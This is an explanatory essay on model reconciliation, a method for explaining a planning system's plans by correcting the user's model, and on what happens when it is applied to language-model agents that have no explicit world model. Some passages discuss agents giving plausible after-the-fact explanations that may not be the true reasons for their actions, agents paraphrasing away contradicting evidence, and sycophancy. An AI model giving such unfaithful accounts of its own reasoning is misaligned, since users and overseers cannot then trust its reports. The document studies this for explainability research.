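# What model reconciliation means when an agent has no explicit world model

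## Model reconciliation and what it assumes about the agent

Model reconciliation is a method for explaining an automated system's plans to the people who work with it. A plan that follows from the system's own model of a task can look wasteful or wrong to a person whose model is different. The system therefore compares the two models, finds the differences that make the plan look odd, and tells the person just enough of them for the plan to make sense. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues proposed the method for robots and other planning systems in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). In most earlier work, the planner had justified its decisions using only its own model, which they likened to a soliloquy. Such an explanation may satisfy an engineer who knows how the planner works, but it does little for a user who has a different model in mind.

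Model reconciliation requires two models that can be compared. Planning systems supply them, but language-model agents do not. A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, choosing its actions based on the text in its context (all the text the model receives when it produces an output). Its users want explanations as much as a robot's users do, but there is no file where they can read the task description it worked from. How much this matters depends on what purpose that description serves in a planning system.

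### Planning models

Classical planning is the problem of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal. The program that solves it, called a planner, works from a planning model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) uses the textbook form, in which the model lists the facts that can be true or false (the arm is tucked, the robot is at location 1), the facts that hold at the start, the facts that must hold at the end, and the available actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects that make some facts true and others false. Taking an action in state s produces the state (s \ deleted facts) ∪ added facts, and all other facts stay the same. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. It is optimal if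 no other valid plan has a lower total cost.

Researchers usually write such models in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a text format that planners can load. A PDDL file is the standard example of an explicit world model, which is a model that a person or program can read, compare item by item and edit.

### Changing the user's model

Model reconciliation involves two models. The agent's model, A, is the description of states, actions, effects, costs and goals from which the agent derives its plan. The user's model, U, is what the user takes the agent's model to be. In the original setting, both models are PDDL files, but U is only the system's approximation of what the user expects. As Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) remark in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, there is "no PDDL inside the human's head".

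Let cost(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, infinite if the plan is invalid there, and let best(M) be the cost of the cheapest valid plan in M. A model reconciliation problem consists of the two models and a plan that is optimal for the agent:

cost(π, A) = best(A)

The plan needs explaining when cost(π, U) > best(U), that is, when the user can think of something cheaper or thinks the plan would fail. A full explanation is a set of edits E to the user's model after which the plan is optimal there too:

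cost(π, U + E) = best(U + E)

The agent can also remove the user's puzzlement by doing what the user expected, which planning researchers call explicable planning. This makes the agent somewhat less efficient, and it is sometimes impossible because the expected plan would fail on the real machine. Model reconciliation keeps the agent's plan and tries to change the user's expectations instead.

To search for E, the algorithm of Chakraborti and colleagues first breaks both models into lists of single statements, such as "move has the precondition arm-tucked" or "the initial state contains robot-at-location-1". Starting from the user's model, it then tries sets of edits, smaller sets first. Each edit either adds a statement that the agent's model contains or removes one that the agent's model lacks. For each resulting model, the algorithm calls a planner to check whether any plan is better than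 π. The edits that produce the first model with no better plan form an explanation of the smallest possible size.

Model reconciliation requires the plan to be optimal in the edited model because a user who asks "why this plan?" is also asking why the planner didn't choose another, and may have any alternative in mind. An optimal plan ensures that no alternative is better in that model, whereas a plan that merely works could leave a better one, perhaps one that rests on another mistake in the user's model. The requirement assumes that the user can plan as well as the planner, which overestimates most users. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest relaxing it, so that a plan counts as explained once it is within some margin of optimal.

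### The four requirements

Chakraborti and colleagues judge explanations by four requirements:

- Completeness. The plan is optimal in the edited user's model. (Their 2017 definition also admits partial explanations, which only narrow the gap between the plan's cost and the best cost.)
- Conciseness. The explanation contains few edits. The count is a rough proxy for the effort of taking it in.
- Monotonicity. The explanation is complete and stays complete whatever else the user later learns about the agent's model. Formally, for every set of true edits E′ that contains E, cost(π, U + E′) = best(U + E′).
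- Computability. The planner can find the explanation without too much work.

These properties conflict. The simplest explanation lists every difference between the two models, which Chakraborti and colleagues call a model patch explanation. It is complete, monotonic and trivial to compute, but it may be far too long for anyone to use. A plan patch explanation lists only differences in the actions that occur in the plan. It is also easy to compute, but it can include irrelevant facts and omit a difference elsewhere in the model that makes a rival plan look good. The two kinds worth searching for are minimally complete and minimally monotonic explanations. A minimally complete explanation is the shortest one that makes the plan optimal, and a minimally monotonic explanation is the shortest one that keeps it optimal even if further differences are revealed.

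### The Fetch robot

The standard example concerns Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. Fetch has to tuck its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over, as a photograph in Chakraborti and colleagues' paper shows. Someone new to the robot would have no reason to know that it has to do this first.

The task is to carry a block from one location to another. Suppose every action costs 1, so that the cost of a plan is its number of steps. The user expects three steps: pick up, move, put down. The robot takes four: pick up, tuck, move, put down. The user's model lacks three facts that the robot's model contains:

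- moving requires a tucked arm;
- moving requires a crouch;
- tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch.

Both models include a separate crouch action. With three missing facts, the user might hold any of eight models, depending on which facts the user has learned, and it is easy to work through all eight.

| What the user has learned | Cheapest plan in the user's model | The robot's four-step plan in that model |
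|---|---|---|
| Nothing | pick up, move, put down | valid, one step too long |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | pick up, tuck, move, put down | optimal |
| Moving requires a crouch | pick up, crouch, move, put down | invalid |
| Tucking also crouches | pick up, move, put down | valid, one step too long |
| Moving requires a tucked arm and a crouch | pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | invalid |
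| Moving requires a tucked arm; tucking also crouches | pick up, tuck, move, put down | optimal |
| Moving requires a crouch; tucking also crouches | pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down | optimal, tied with crouching |
| All three facts | pick up, tuck, move, put down | optimal |

Telling the user that moving requires a tucked arm rules out the three-step plan and leaves the robot's plan as the best one. No other single fact does this, so that fact is the minimally complete explanation.

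This explanation is also fragile. Suppose the user later learns, perhaps from the manual, that moving also requires the robot to crouch. The user still doesn't know that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch, so the robot now seems to have skipped a step, and the explanation no longer justifies the plan. To prevent this, the robot has to convey both that tucking makes it crouch and one of the two requirements for moving. Chakraborti and colleagues give the pair with the crouching requirement. That pair leaves out the tucked-arm requirement, so the shortest complete explanation need not be part of a shortest monotonic one.

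The table also shows that a user who has heard only the printed pair will regard tucking and crouching as equally good. The user may well ask why the robot tucked, but the definition requires no further explanation because it counts a tie as optimal.

In a user study also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested whether people explain things this way. Participants played a robot in a collapsed building, with a map that no longer matched the one held by the commander outside. Each participant explained twelve plans by annotating the commander's map. Twelve people had no limit on length, and they mostly communicated every difference between the maps. Ten others were told to use as little information as possible, and Sreedharan and colleagues report that most of their explanations were minimally complete. In a companion study, most participants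 could tell from explanations of this kind whether a plan was valid and optimal. These results are encouraging but modest. The experimenters had shown participants how to annotate a map, so the results bear more on which differences people select than on whether they would explain by pointing out differences without being prompted. The study also used a map, which is a highly explicit model.

### What later work relaxed

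The 2017 formulation takes both models as given. The assumption that the user's model is known drew criticism early, and much of the later work drops it. Sreedharan and colleagues allow the user's model to have uncertain entries, such as a precondition that the user may or may not know about. With k uncertain entries there are 2^k possible user models, and the system can look for one explanation that works in all of them or ask questions to narrow the set. Model-free model reconciliation goes further and replaces the user's model with a proxy learned from human data. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) is motivated by the same criticism, that users don't want to spell out an entire mental model for a robot helper.

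Other extensions change the kind of task. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, applied reconciliation to systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion, in order to explain why a task has no solution. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, point out that the method does not depend on PDDL, and that the model can be a graph or a logic program. Either one can still be compared with another model of the same kind. The relaxations mostly concern what is assumed about the user, and the agent nearly always has a model to consult.

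### What "no explicit world model" means

A language-model agent has no explicit world model, but it can still have information about the world. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that a system can acquire such knowledge without a training objective aimed at modelling the world. A language model trained to predict the next token of general text may learn a lot about what causes what. This information makes up the agent's implicit model, which is whatever guides its actions in a task but is not stored in a form that anyone can read, compare and edit.

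The information is also stored in several places. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) distinguishes knowledge in the model's weights, which come from training, from material in its context, such as recent conversation, records of tool calls and the agent's own earlier reasoning. The agent may also retrieve text from external documents and databases. Its information about its tools comes largely from descriptions in the prompt, so a developer can add a tool by adding a paragraph to the prompt.

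Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, compare this inventory with what an explicit model would contain. The agent has tool descriptions in ordinary prose instead of a planner's preconditions and effects for each action, and it reconstructs the task at each call to the model instead of having a fixed goal. Its general facts are implicit in the weights and partly unreliable, and Upreti and colleagues consider its knowledge of cause and effect largely absent. They conclude that current agents have only fragments of a world model, scattered over prompts, weights, memory stores, tools and the code that runs the loop, which makes the fragments hard to inspect and update. Their argument is based on how such systems work, not on an experiment. Their claim about causal knowledge is open to dispute, but it is hard to dispute that the fragments are scattered.

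Someone might object that much of this material is perfectly readable. A prompt is text, and so is a note in the agent's memory. But being readable is only half of what a planning file offers. The planner derives its plan from the file, all of the file and nothing else. A sentence in the context is one input among many, and the language model may use it, misread it or pass over it. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) gives a reason to expect trouble here. Training on next-token prediction encourages a model to extract whatever it needs for the next output, and nothing in that objective guarantees a stable representation of what is true. (Robots that converse through a language model can avoid the problem by keeping their own model explicit, as in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025), where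 the robot's side remains in PDDL.)

### An invented example

In an invented example, a developer asks a coding agent to add a command handler to a web service. The natural way to write it in recent Python is with a match statement, available since version 3.10. The agent instead writes a long chain of if-else tests, and avoids other newer features elsewhere in the change, because it assumes the production server runs Python 3.9. The developer believes the server runs 3.12, thinks the agent assumes this too, and finds the code needlessly clumsy.

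This would be easy to solve as a planning problem. The agent's model would contain the statement that production runs Python 3.9, so in that model a match statement would lead to code that the server cannot run. The developer's model would contain 3.12 instead. A search over the differences between the models would return the version number. The explanation "this code is for Python 3.9" would show the developer why the long chain of tests was the best available choice.

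Either the agent or the developer may be wrong about the server. Someone may have upgraded it last month, or the developer may be thinking of the test machine. If it runs 3.11, both are wrong. The original framework allows for this. Sreedharan and colleagues note that the agent's model "need not be the ground truth", and that a longer dialogue might end with the agent correcting its own model. So "the agent assumed 3.9" can correctly explain the code even if the assumption is false. The first step is to establish what the agent was assuming. If that assumption is false, the developer should now correct the agent, and if it is true, the developer's own belief needs correcting.

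### The four jobs of the agent's model

In the Fetch example, the agent's model generates the plan, supplies the true edits, limits the search for an explanation, and lets anyone check the result. The coding agent has nothing that does all four of these jobs.

A planning algorithm takes a model and a required property, such as optimality, and returns a plan with that property. Because any sound algorithm would do this, Chakraborti and colleagues can, in their survey, treat explanations in terms of the model as independent of the algorithm. If the robot's plan and the user's expected plan are each optimal in their respective models, any disagreement over which plan is best comes from a difference between the models. The robot is therefore justified in citing a model difference as the reason for its plan.

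For a language-model agent, that inference is unsafe. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) describes how such agents predict the effects of their actions inside the language model, without a separate model of how actions change the state, and how false beliefs can accumulate as they do. Some agents have no plan to explain, such as the simplest kind in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), which picks each action in response to the latest feedback. Others announce a way of planning, and the paper examines whether they keep to it or fall back on reacting one step at a time. The coding agent might have written its chain of tests because it believed the server ran Python 3.9, but it might also have copied the style of the surrounding files or followed a habit from training text that predates the match statement. The code would look the same in all three cases, though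 the version number is the reason for it only in the first.

The true edits also come from the agent's model. The algorithm of Chakraborti and colleagues requires every edit to agree with the planner's model. Without this condition, they note, the planner could offer explanations that contradict its own model and so deceive the user. Meeting the condition takes only a lookup. If the Fetch robot cites a tucked arm, a line in its model file lists a tucked arm as a precondition of moving.

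The coding agent can also produce a sentence that sounds just like a model edit, such as "production runs Python 3.9, so I avoided match statements", but there is no line in an explicit model to check it against. The sentence may report the assumption that shaped the code, or it may be a plausible reason that the language model composed when the developer asked. A false explanation would work on the developer just as well as a true one, because either would make the code look sensible. The safeguard against deception is therefore lost without anyone having to remove it deliberately.

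The search for an explanation also relies on explicit models, because two explicit models differ by a finite list of statements and the search can be confined to that list. An explanation always exists, since giving the user the whole list makes their model equal to the agent's, in which the plan is assumed to be optimal. Finding a short explanation is harder, because n differences give 2^n candidate models, or 1,024 for ten differences. In the experiments of Chakraborti and colleagues on a block-stacking task, finding a minimally complete explanation took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and nearly two hours with ten. On block-stacking and rover problems with ten differences, one to three facts were enough to explain the plan.

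This difficulty probably can't be avoided in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (2022) proves that, with unit costs, deciding whether an explanation of a given size k exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which places the problem one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. The problem is hard because one has to search over sets of k edits and, for each set, rule out every shorter plan.

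This search is hard, but it is finite. For the coding agent, though, we cannot list the differences, so we cannot search their subsets or fall back on giving the user the whole list. The relevant difference might be the Python version, a style rule in the prompt, a note about another service that the agent retrieved from memory, or a belief that the team dislikes match statements. Each of these can be divided further (which server? which team?), and there is no clear place to stop. Vocabulary is another problem, because reconciliation assumes that the user and the agent share a set of terms. Sreedharan and colleagues observe in their book that a system with a learned or inscrutable model may not represent the task in the user's terms. A developer can treat "production runs 3.9" as a single difference, but the agent may have no internal representation that corresponds to it.

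Once the Fetch robot has offered an explanation, anybody with the two files can check it by applying the edits to the user's model, running a planner on the result and comparing costs. The check hardly depends on the robot's honesty. Chakraborti and colleagues used off-the-shelf software for this, one program to compute plans and another to validate them. In their 2020 survey, they treat such checking as part of an explanation's purpose, since the person who receives it should be able to work out that the plan has the claimed property.

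A developer can check part of the coding agent's explanation. Python 3.9 does reject match statements, and the developer can log in to the server to see which version it runs. Neither check shows that the agent was relying on the version number when it wrote the code. Nor can anyone compute whether the chain of tests was the agent's best option, because there is no list of action costs and no fixed statement of the goal. Correcting the agent raises a similar problem. Suppose the server actually runs 3.12 and the developer says so in the chat. In a planning file, the correction would replace one line, and the next plan would follow from the new line. Here it adds a sentence to the context, while the old assumption may remain in the weights, in a stored note or in code the agent has already written. Upreti and colleagues describe agents that get a tool result contradicting their earlier context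 and paraphrase it until the two agree, when they should have revised what they had. If the agent replies "understood, 3.12" and then writes another chain of tests, the developer has no entry to inspect to find out what happened to the correction. A stand-in for the missing model has to make up for this, or reconciliation has to manage with fewer than four of the jobs done.

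## The view that an explicit model must be built first

On one view, someone must build an explicit model for a language-model agent before anyone can reconcile anything with it. Reconciliation, as Sarwar describes it, brings the user's model closer to the agent's, and if the agent has no model, there is nothing to bring the user's closer to. A supporter would ask what could make it true that the coding agent "believed" production runs Python 3.9. The agent has no planning file to check, so talk of belief may be just a convenient way to describe the code it wrote.

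The best reason to insist on a real model of the agent, even when an approximate model of the user is enough, is that errors about the agent can be harder to detect. Planning researchers already approximate the user's model and could presumably approximate the agent's too. If they misjudge what the user expects, the user will be puzzled by the explanation and can say so. But a wrong guess about what the agent assumed may go unnoticed, because a false explanation can satisfy the user as well as a true one.

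### When "belief" is the right word

Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London, wrote in an earlier paper that systems built on language models "do not literally have beliefs". In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects some readers' interpretation that such systems cannot have beliefs, and explains that the statement was shorthand for a point about usage. When a person says something, we can normally say that the person believes it, but it is not always appropriate to say so of a language model that produces the same sentence.

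How appropriate it is to speak of a system's beliefs depends on the system. The simplest case is the bare language model, a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns probabilities for the next one. It does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, and Shanahan finds it misleading to speak of its beliefs, because "the very idea of belief is bound up with behaviour". A chatbot does behave, and people naturally say that it "thinks" something, which helps them follow the conversation, but Shanahan would still add caveats. If you ask a simple chatbot whether the pot over there is full of water, it can't go and look. For Shanahan, the word "belief" applies most naturally when someone finds out something like this and then speaks and acts differently.

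Shanahan's warning applies less as engineers add vision, web access, the ability to run code and eventually a body. A coding agent already has some of these abilities. It can log in to the server, find that it runs Python 3.12 and start using match statements, roughly as a person checks a belief by looking. The argument therefore gives only limited support to the view that an explicit model must be built first, because the warning is weaker for agents that act on the world, and these are the agents whose actions need explaining.

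Still, even where the word fits perfectly, as it does for people, applying it doesn't provide a list of statements that a program can compare with another list. Someone has to produce that list, and researchers have tried several ways of doing so.

### Adding facts to a robot's planning file

Moorman, Zhao and colleagues keep the robot's model in PDDL and use language models only to translate. In *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, a person and a robot host a dinner party together, and neither of them starts with all the relevant facts. The robot's model yields a policy for the robot and a prediction of the person's policy. The person likewise has a policy and expects the robot to follow a certain one. Reconciliation looks for the explanations that minimize the sum of two distances:

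d(robot's policy as the person predicts it, robot's actual policy) + d(person's policy as the robot predicts it, person's actual policy)

The process ends when both distances are below a small threshold, meaning that the two sides predict each other well enough. The original method instead checks whether the robot's plan is optimal in the person's model.

An exchange goes as follows:

1. The person interrupts, or the robot sees the person do something it had not predicted and asks about it in a fixed form of words.
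2. A language model reads the person's answer and works out whether the robot or the person lacks a fact, and which fact it is.
3. If the robot lacks it, another language model updates the PDDL model, and solving the new planning problem gives the robot a new policy.
4. The robot states the change, again in a fixed form of words, and the person repeats it back to confirm that both have understood.

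Moorman and colleagues proposed a user study but did not report one, so there is no evidence yet of how well this works with people. They planned to count how many facts would have to change for the two models to match. They also restricted the study to models that are incomplete but correct, so every repair would add a fact. The Python example would fall outside the study because "production runs 3.9" and "production runs 3.12" contradict each other, and someone has to delete one.

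The translation in step 3 can also go wrong without anyone noticing. *PDDLCoder* (2026) presents a system that writes planning files from plain-language descriptions, and it distinguishes files with syntax errors, files with no solution, and files that can be solved but whose plans conflict with the task as described. The planner detects only the first two. Having the person repeat the update back can catch a misunderstanding in the conversation, but not an error in the PDDL.

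### Letting the user overwrite an entry

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, by Besch, Mai and colleagues, addresses the case where the robot is wrong. Their robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. The user steers, and the robot offers to complete actions such as grasping a cup. When it fails to offer an action, the user can ask why.

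The robot has three explicit models. An object database lists the kinds of object it knows, and a world model lists the objects it currently detects. An action model records which actions are available, which are blocked, and which precondition each blocked action is missing. Suppose the user asks, "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" A language model extracts the action and the object, then matches "greenish cup" to the database entry for a green mug. It checks whether grasping the mug is available. If not, it looks for a green mug among the detected objects, and if it finds one, it searches the blocked actions for an unmet precondition. The robot reports one of five divergences, depending on where the search stops.

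| What the user has wrong about the robot | Example | Where the mismatch shows up | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knows this kind of object | Grasping a toy pineapple | Object database | Usually nothing without an expert |
| It has detected this object | A purple mug missing from the list of detected objects | World model | Move the robot for a better view, or have the object added |
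| It can perform this kind of action | Cutting an apple | Action is neither available nor blocked | Usually nothing without an expert |
| It can perform this action now | Pouring into a mug when the robot has no record of holding a thermos | Blocked actions | Correct the recorded state |
| It cannot perform this action | Grasping an apple that is within its abilities | Available actions | Go ahead, or be more specific |

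The user can then accept the explanation or dispute it. If the robot reports that the microwave is closed and the user answers, "But the microwave is open!", the system overwrites the entry and recomputes the available actions. If an object is missing, a model that can process images first searches the camera image for it and may suggest moving the wheelchair. If that fails, the system adds the object based on what the user said, and the user drives the arm to it to record its position.

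Besch and colleagues tested the method on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It correctly explained why an object was missing in 100% of runs and which precondition was unmet in 78.79%, and it gave a correct recovery suggestion in 78.12%. The same image-reading model did much worse on all three tests when it had the camera picture but not the robot's models. Many of the precondition errors came from names. The database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misread as a bag. Adding a short dictionary of unusual terms raised the precondition score to 92.42%.

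These are small tests. One of the researchers and a language model graded the answers, and the experimenters themselves asked the real robot the questions. Still, the comparison with the picture-only version shows that the right answers came from the robot's files and not from common sense about kitchens. When the robot reports a missing precondition, that line in the action model is what blocked the action. The language model can misread the line, but anyone can look it up and catch the mistake.

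Both robots depend on a model whose objects, facts and actions people chose in advance. Nobody has written such a model for a typical web service, with its servers, style rules and half-finished migrations, so a coding agent would probably have to write most of it itself.

### Having the agent write down its beliefs

Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, have a language-model agent do this in ordinary prose. Their main aim was to save memory, since an agent's history grows with every step, but the design also produces something close to a readable model. It calls the language model twice per step:

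- Update. The language model receives the task instructions, the previous belief text, the last action and its result, and writes a new belief text.
- Act. The language model receives the instructions and the new belief text, without the history, and chooses an action.

In Wordle, a game of guessing a secret five-letter word, a belief text might list the excluded letters and note that A is third and R is fourth. The agent has to choose its next guess from that text because it no longer has the earlier guesses. A coding agent built this way would need a line such as "production runs Python 3.9" to carry the version over from an earlier step, and a developer could read and change that line.

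Without special training, this design often lowers performance. Lidayan and colleagues tested three language models on five tasks, including word and number puzzles, twenty questions and customer service. Success was lower than when the same model worked from its full history, by up to 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50% for DeepSeek V3 and 58% for DeepSeek R1. The belief texts often contained omissions or errors, and the errors carried over into later steps. In one game of Mastermind, where the secret code was 4518, R1 guessed 4517 and was told that three digits were in the right place. While updating its belief, it cited feedback on a guess it had never made, concluded that the 7 was correct, and ruled out the true code.

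Training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with rewards for accurate belief texts as well as for finishing the task closes much of the gap. In a code-guessing game, the trained model made slightly fewer wrong guesses than a version trained with the full history (9.0 against 9.7) and used 60% less memory. It still did worse than the full-history version in a programming task where the agent questions a simulated user before writing a function. There it passed 47.9% of the hidden tests, against 51.9% with the full history and 45.5% without the rewards for accurate beliefs. The programming task is the closest to real work, but it involved only a single function of at most 50 lines. An agent that edits a large codebase would have to copy into its belief text whatever code it needed for the next edit.

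An inaccurate belief text can still be useful for reconciliation if the agent acts on it, because the text then explains what the agent does. The Mastermind agent's belief was false, but it was written down and it explained the next guess. Someone who knew the history could have pointed to the feedback the agent had invented and corrected it.

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes the text easier to compare item by item. One language model writes separate claims, each labelled on a scale from "confirmed" to "unknown", and a second chooses actions from those claims, the goal and the latest observation. After training on text adventure games, the pair succeeded in 72.8% of tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model and 79.3% with a 4-billion-parameter one. Agents trained to act directly from the history succeeded in 58.3% and 74.0%. So a written belief can improve performance,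 at least for small models in text adventure games.

The labels are less impressive. Singh and colleagues scored them with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a probability. It improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode, but that is still worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would score. The scoring treats "unknown" as a probability of zero, which may explain part of the poor result. The designers also chose what the beliefs have to cover, such as the agent's location, inventory and progress, and they excluded plans and intentions from the text, so a user can't learn from it what the agent is trying to do next.

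### When a planner computes the action

An explicit model establishes why an agent did something only if the agent used the model to choose the action. That condition holds most clearly when a planner, rather than a language model, computes the action. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Google DeepMind, 2025) shows that a language model can still write the explicit model. The language model turns a game's rules and some sample games into a Python program that lists the legal moves, computes the next position and detects the end of the game. A search algorithm then tries out moves in that program and picks one. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) reproduced the approach on simple games. In Connect Four, the approach beat the same language model choosing moves directly by 29 games to 1.

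Such a program covers only what someone put into it. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak rule to a small board game. The rule decided 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. A program without the rule matched every move in the sample of random games used to check it and was right about at least 98% of the positions that came up in its own searches. It still won only 40.4% of its games against an opponent with the full rules, compared with the 49.5% expected in an even match.

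If a random game triggers a rule with probability r, the chance that N random games all miss it is (1 − r)^N. When r is 2.5%, a check of 20 games misses the rule 60% of the time, and a check of 100 games misses it about 8% of the time. When the instructions left the rule out, the language model encoded the rules it had been told but did not infer the missing one under any tested condition, even when shown more examples.

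The omission makes the planner play badly, but the explanation of its moves is still correct. The planner ignored the tiebreak because the program doesn't contain it, and a user who compares the program with the rulebook can find the gap and fill it. Anything missing from the program can affect a move only by its absence. This is the strongest argument for building an explicit model, and it holds only if the planner uses nothing besides that model.

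### When a language model reads the model

A language model that reads an explicit world model before deciding may still act for reasons outside that world model. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models that process images an exact simulator for four kinds of interactive task. Agents could try an action in a copy of the environment before taking it. GPT-5 did so in 21% of tasks, and Llama 4 Maverick in nearly all. With the simulator available, average success fell for six of the nine models, and forcing models to consult it made results worse. Agents often discounted what the simulator showed and became more confident in their first guess.

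GPT-5 did gain on three of the four tasks, though only slightly on one. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the performance results may already be out of date. The difficulty for explanation doesn't depend on those results, because as long as an agent is free to overrule the simulator, a user can't cite the simulator's prediction as the reason for what the agent did.

Hybrid designs try to tie the two more closely. In *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, Song and Cai train a separate neural network to predict what each available action would do, whether it is valid and how risky it is. The language model receives a short list of these predictions, chooses an action and predicts the resulting state. If the two predictions differ too much, the language model has to reconsider, and the system may replace a risky action with a safer one. The success rate on four planning benchmarks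 rose from 66.8% to 83.8%, though most of those runs used a program that imitates a language model's behaviour. In live runs with GPT-4o-mini, the share of wrong entries in the predicted states fell from 17.6% to 3.5%, but the agent completed every task with or without the extra network.

Another test gives more reason to doubt that the agent relies on its predictions in any straightforward way. When it had to find its way through a large graph of facts without the network, it succeeded in 83.3% of tasks, even though 88.8% of the entries in its predicted states were wrong. The network doesn't give users a model to edit either. Its predictions are readable, but it stores what it has learned about the environment in numerical weights, as the language model does.

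Written beliefs have the same weakness if the agent also keeps its history. When Lidayan and colleagues left both in the context, DeepSeek R1 sometimes ignored its belief text and worked everything out again from the history. The forecasting agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) updates a written belief at every step but also sees the full history. Its belief text is a useful record, but the forecast might not be based on it.

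ABBEL removes the history, which rules out one alternative source of the action, but the weights are still another. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) find in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* that agents' actions can depart from their measured beliefs.

Developers can't count on agents to build explicit models for their own benefit, either. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. The agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) wrote each game's rules as a Python program and used it to plan. With GPT-5.5, it fully solved 15 of the 25 public games. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, then compared agents that had to maintain such a program with agents that only had to keep notes in prose. With the newer gpt-5.6-sol at its highest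 effort setting, the note-taking agent completed every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Programs that the agent had to check against past observations still gave the best scores, and they worked at lower effort too. But a strong agent could manage without a program, and even the agents that wrote programs chose their own moves and didn't have to follow the program's recommendations.

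A full explicit model for a coding agent would take a lot of work to build, and it would not guarantee true explanations as long as a language model makes the final choice. A partial model can still guarantee that some explanations are true if other software enforces it. Suppose the project's settings name Python 3.9 and an automatic check rejects any code that 3.9 can't run. "This code is for Python 3.9" is then a sound explanation of why the finished code contains no match statement, whatever the language model was relying on, because the check would have rejected one. If the developer changes the setting to 3.12, the check will allow match statements. The agent may still write the long chain of tests instead, but the settings file will no longer explain why.

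## The view that the agent's statements serve as its model

A developer puzzled by the long chain of if-else tests will probably not build a model of the coding agent, because it is much easier to read what the agent wrote about its work, or to ask it. On this view, the agent's sentences can serve as the missing model. The developer can compare the agent's entry "production runs Python 3.9" with their own belief that production runs Python 3.12, and an explanation consists of the sentences on which the two sides differ.

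Two kinds of statement could serve as the agent's model. A stated assumption is a premise that the agent volunteers in its plan, reasoning or messages. An elicited belief is the agent's answer to a direct question about what it takes to be true. They need separate treatment because they can mislead in different ways.

### Volunteering and answering

An agent's stated assumptions are incomplete, because it leaves out whatever it does not notice it is assuming. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) examined 180 pieces of code written by language models. Every task contained at least two design choices that the prompt had left open and the model had not reported, with an average of 3.8 per task. The paper's remedy is to have the model list its assumptions along with the code, under six headings: input validation, data format, error policy, persistence, performance and security. The Python version doesn't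 clearly fit under any of them, so an agent could fill in the whole list and still leave it out.

Telling an agent to look more carefully may not help much either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of twenty requests drawn from the histories of real software projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests in isolation finished only about half of the chains, because they kept building on mistakes they had not noticed. When asked to review work, they could barely distinguish correct work from incorrect work.

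Asking an agent directly can reveal assumptions that it would be unlikely to state unprompted. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) prompted models to state what they assumed about the person they were talking to. The models assumed that people were looking for validation, although people often expect objective information from an AI system.

But an elicited belief is an agent's answer to a particular question, and the answer may change when the question is rephrased or simply asked again. In *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) list features of language models that make it hard to treat the agents built on them as stable individuals. A language model keeps no record of its own between calls, it samples its output at random, and small changes in wording can greatly change its response.

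The answer also comes from a different run of the model than the action did. Suppose the agent wrote its code from context c. When the developer later asks question q, the model answers from c + code + q, so it can use the finished code as evidence. Any programmer who saw that code could guess that its author was avoiding newer Python features. The model can make the same guess, even if the Python version played no part when it wrote the code.

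| What the developer reads | What the context contained when the model wrote it |
|---|---|
| "Production runs 3.9", in the plan | The request and the files the agent had opened |
| "Production runs 3.9", in the closing summary | All of that and the finished code |
| "3.9", in reply to "Which Python version does production run?" | The finished code and a neutral question |
| "Yes", in reply to "Did you avoid match statements because production runs 3.9?" | The finished code and a question that supplies the answer |

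Only the sentence in the plan can have influenced the code, because only the plan was in the context when the agent wrote the code. The agent may still have ignored that sentence.

### The case for relying on statements

Statements have practical advantages over other stand-ins for the agent's model. They are already in the user's language, which avoids the vocabulary problem that arises in other attempts to compare the two models. An agent can produce them in a few sentences, while an explicit model of a web service might take weeks to build. The user can also correct them on the spot. In the experiments of *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, a single outside message of "that's wrong" recovered part of what the agents had lost, whereas a fresh start without that message did not.

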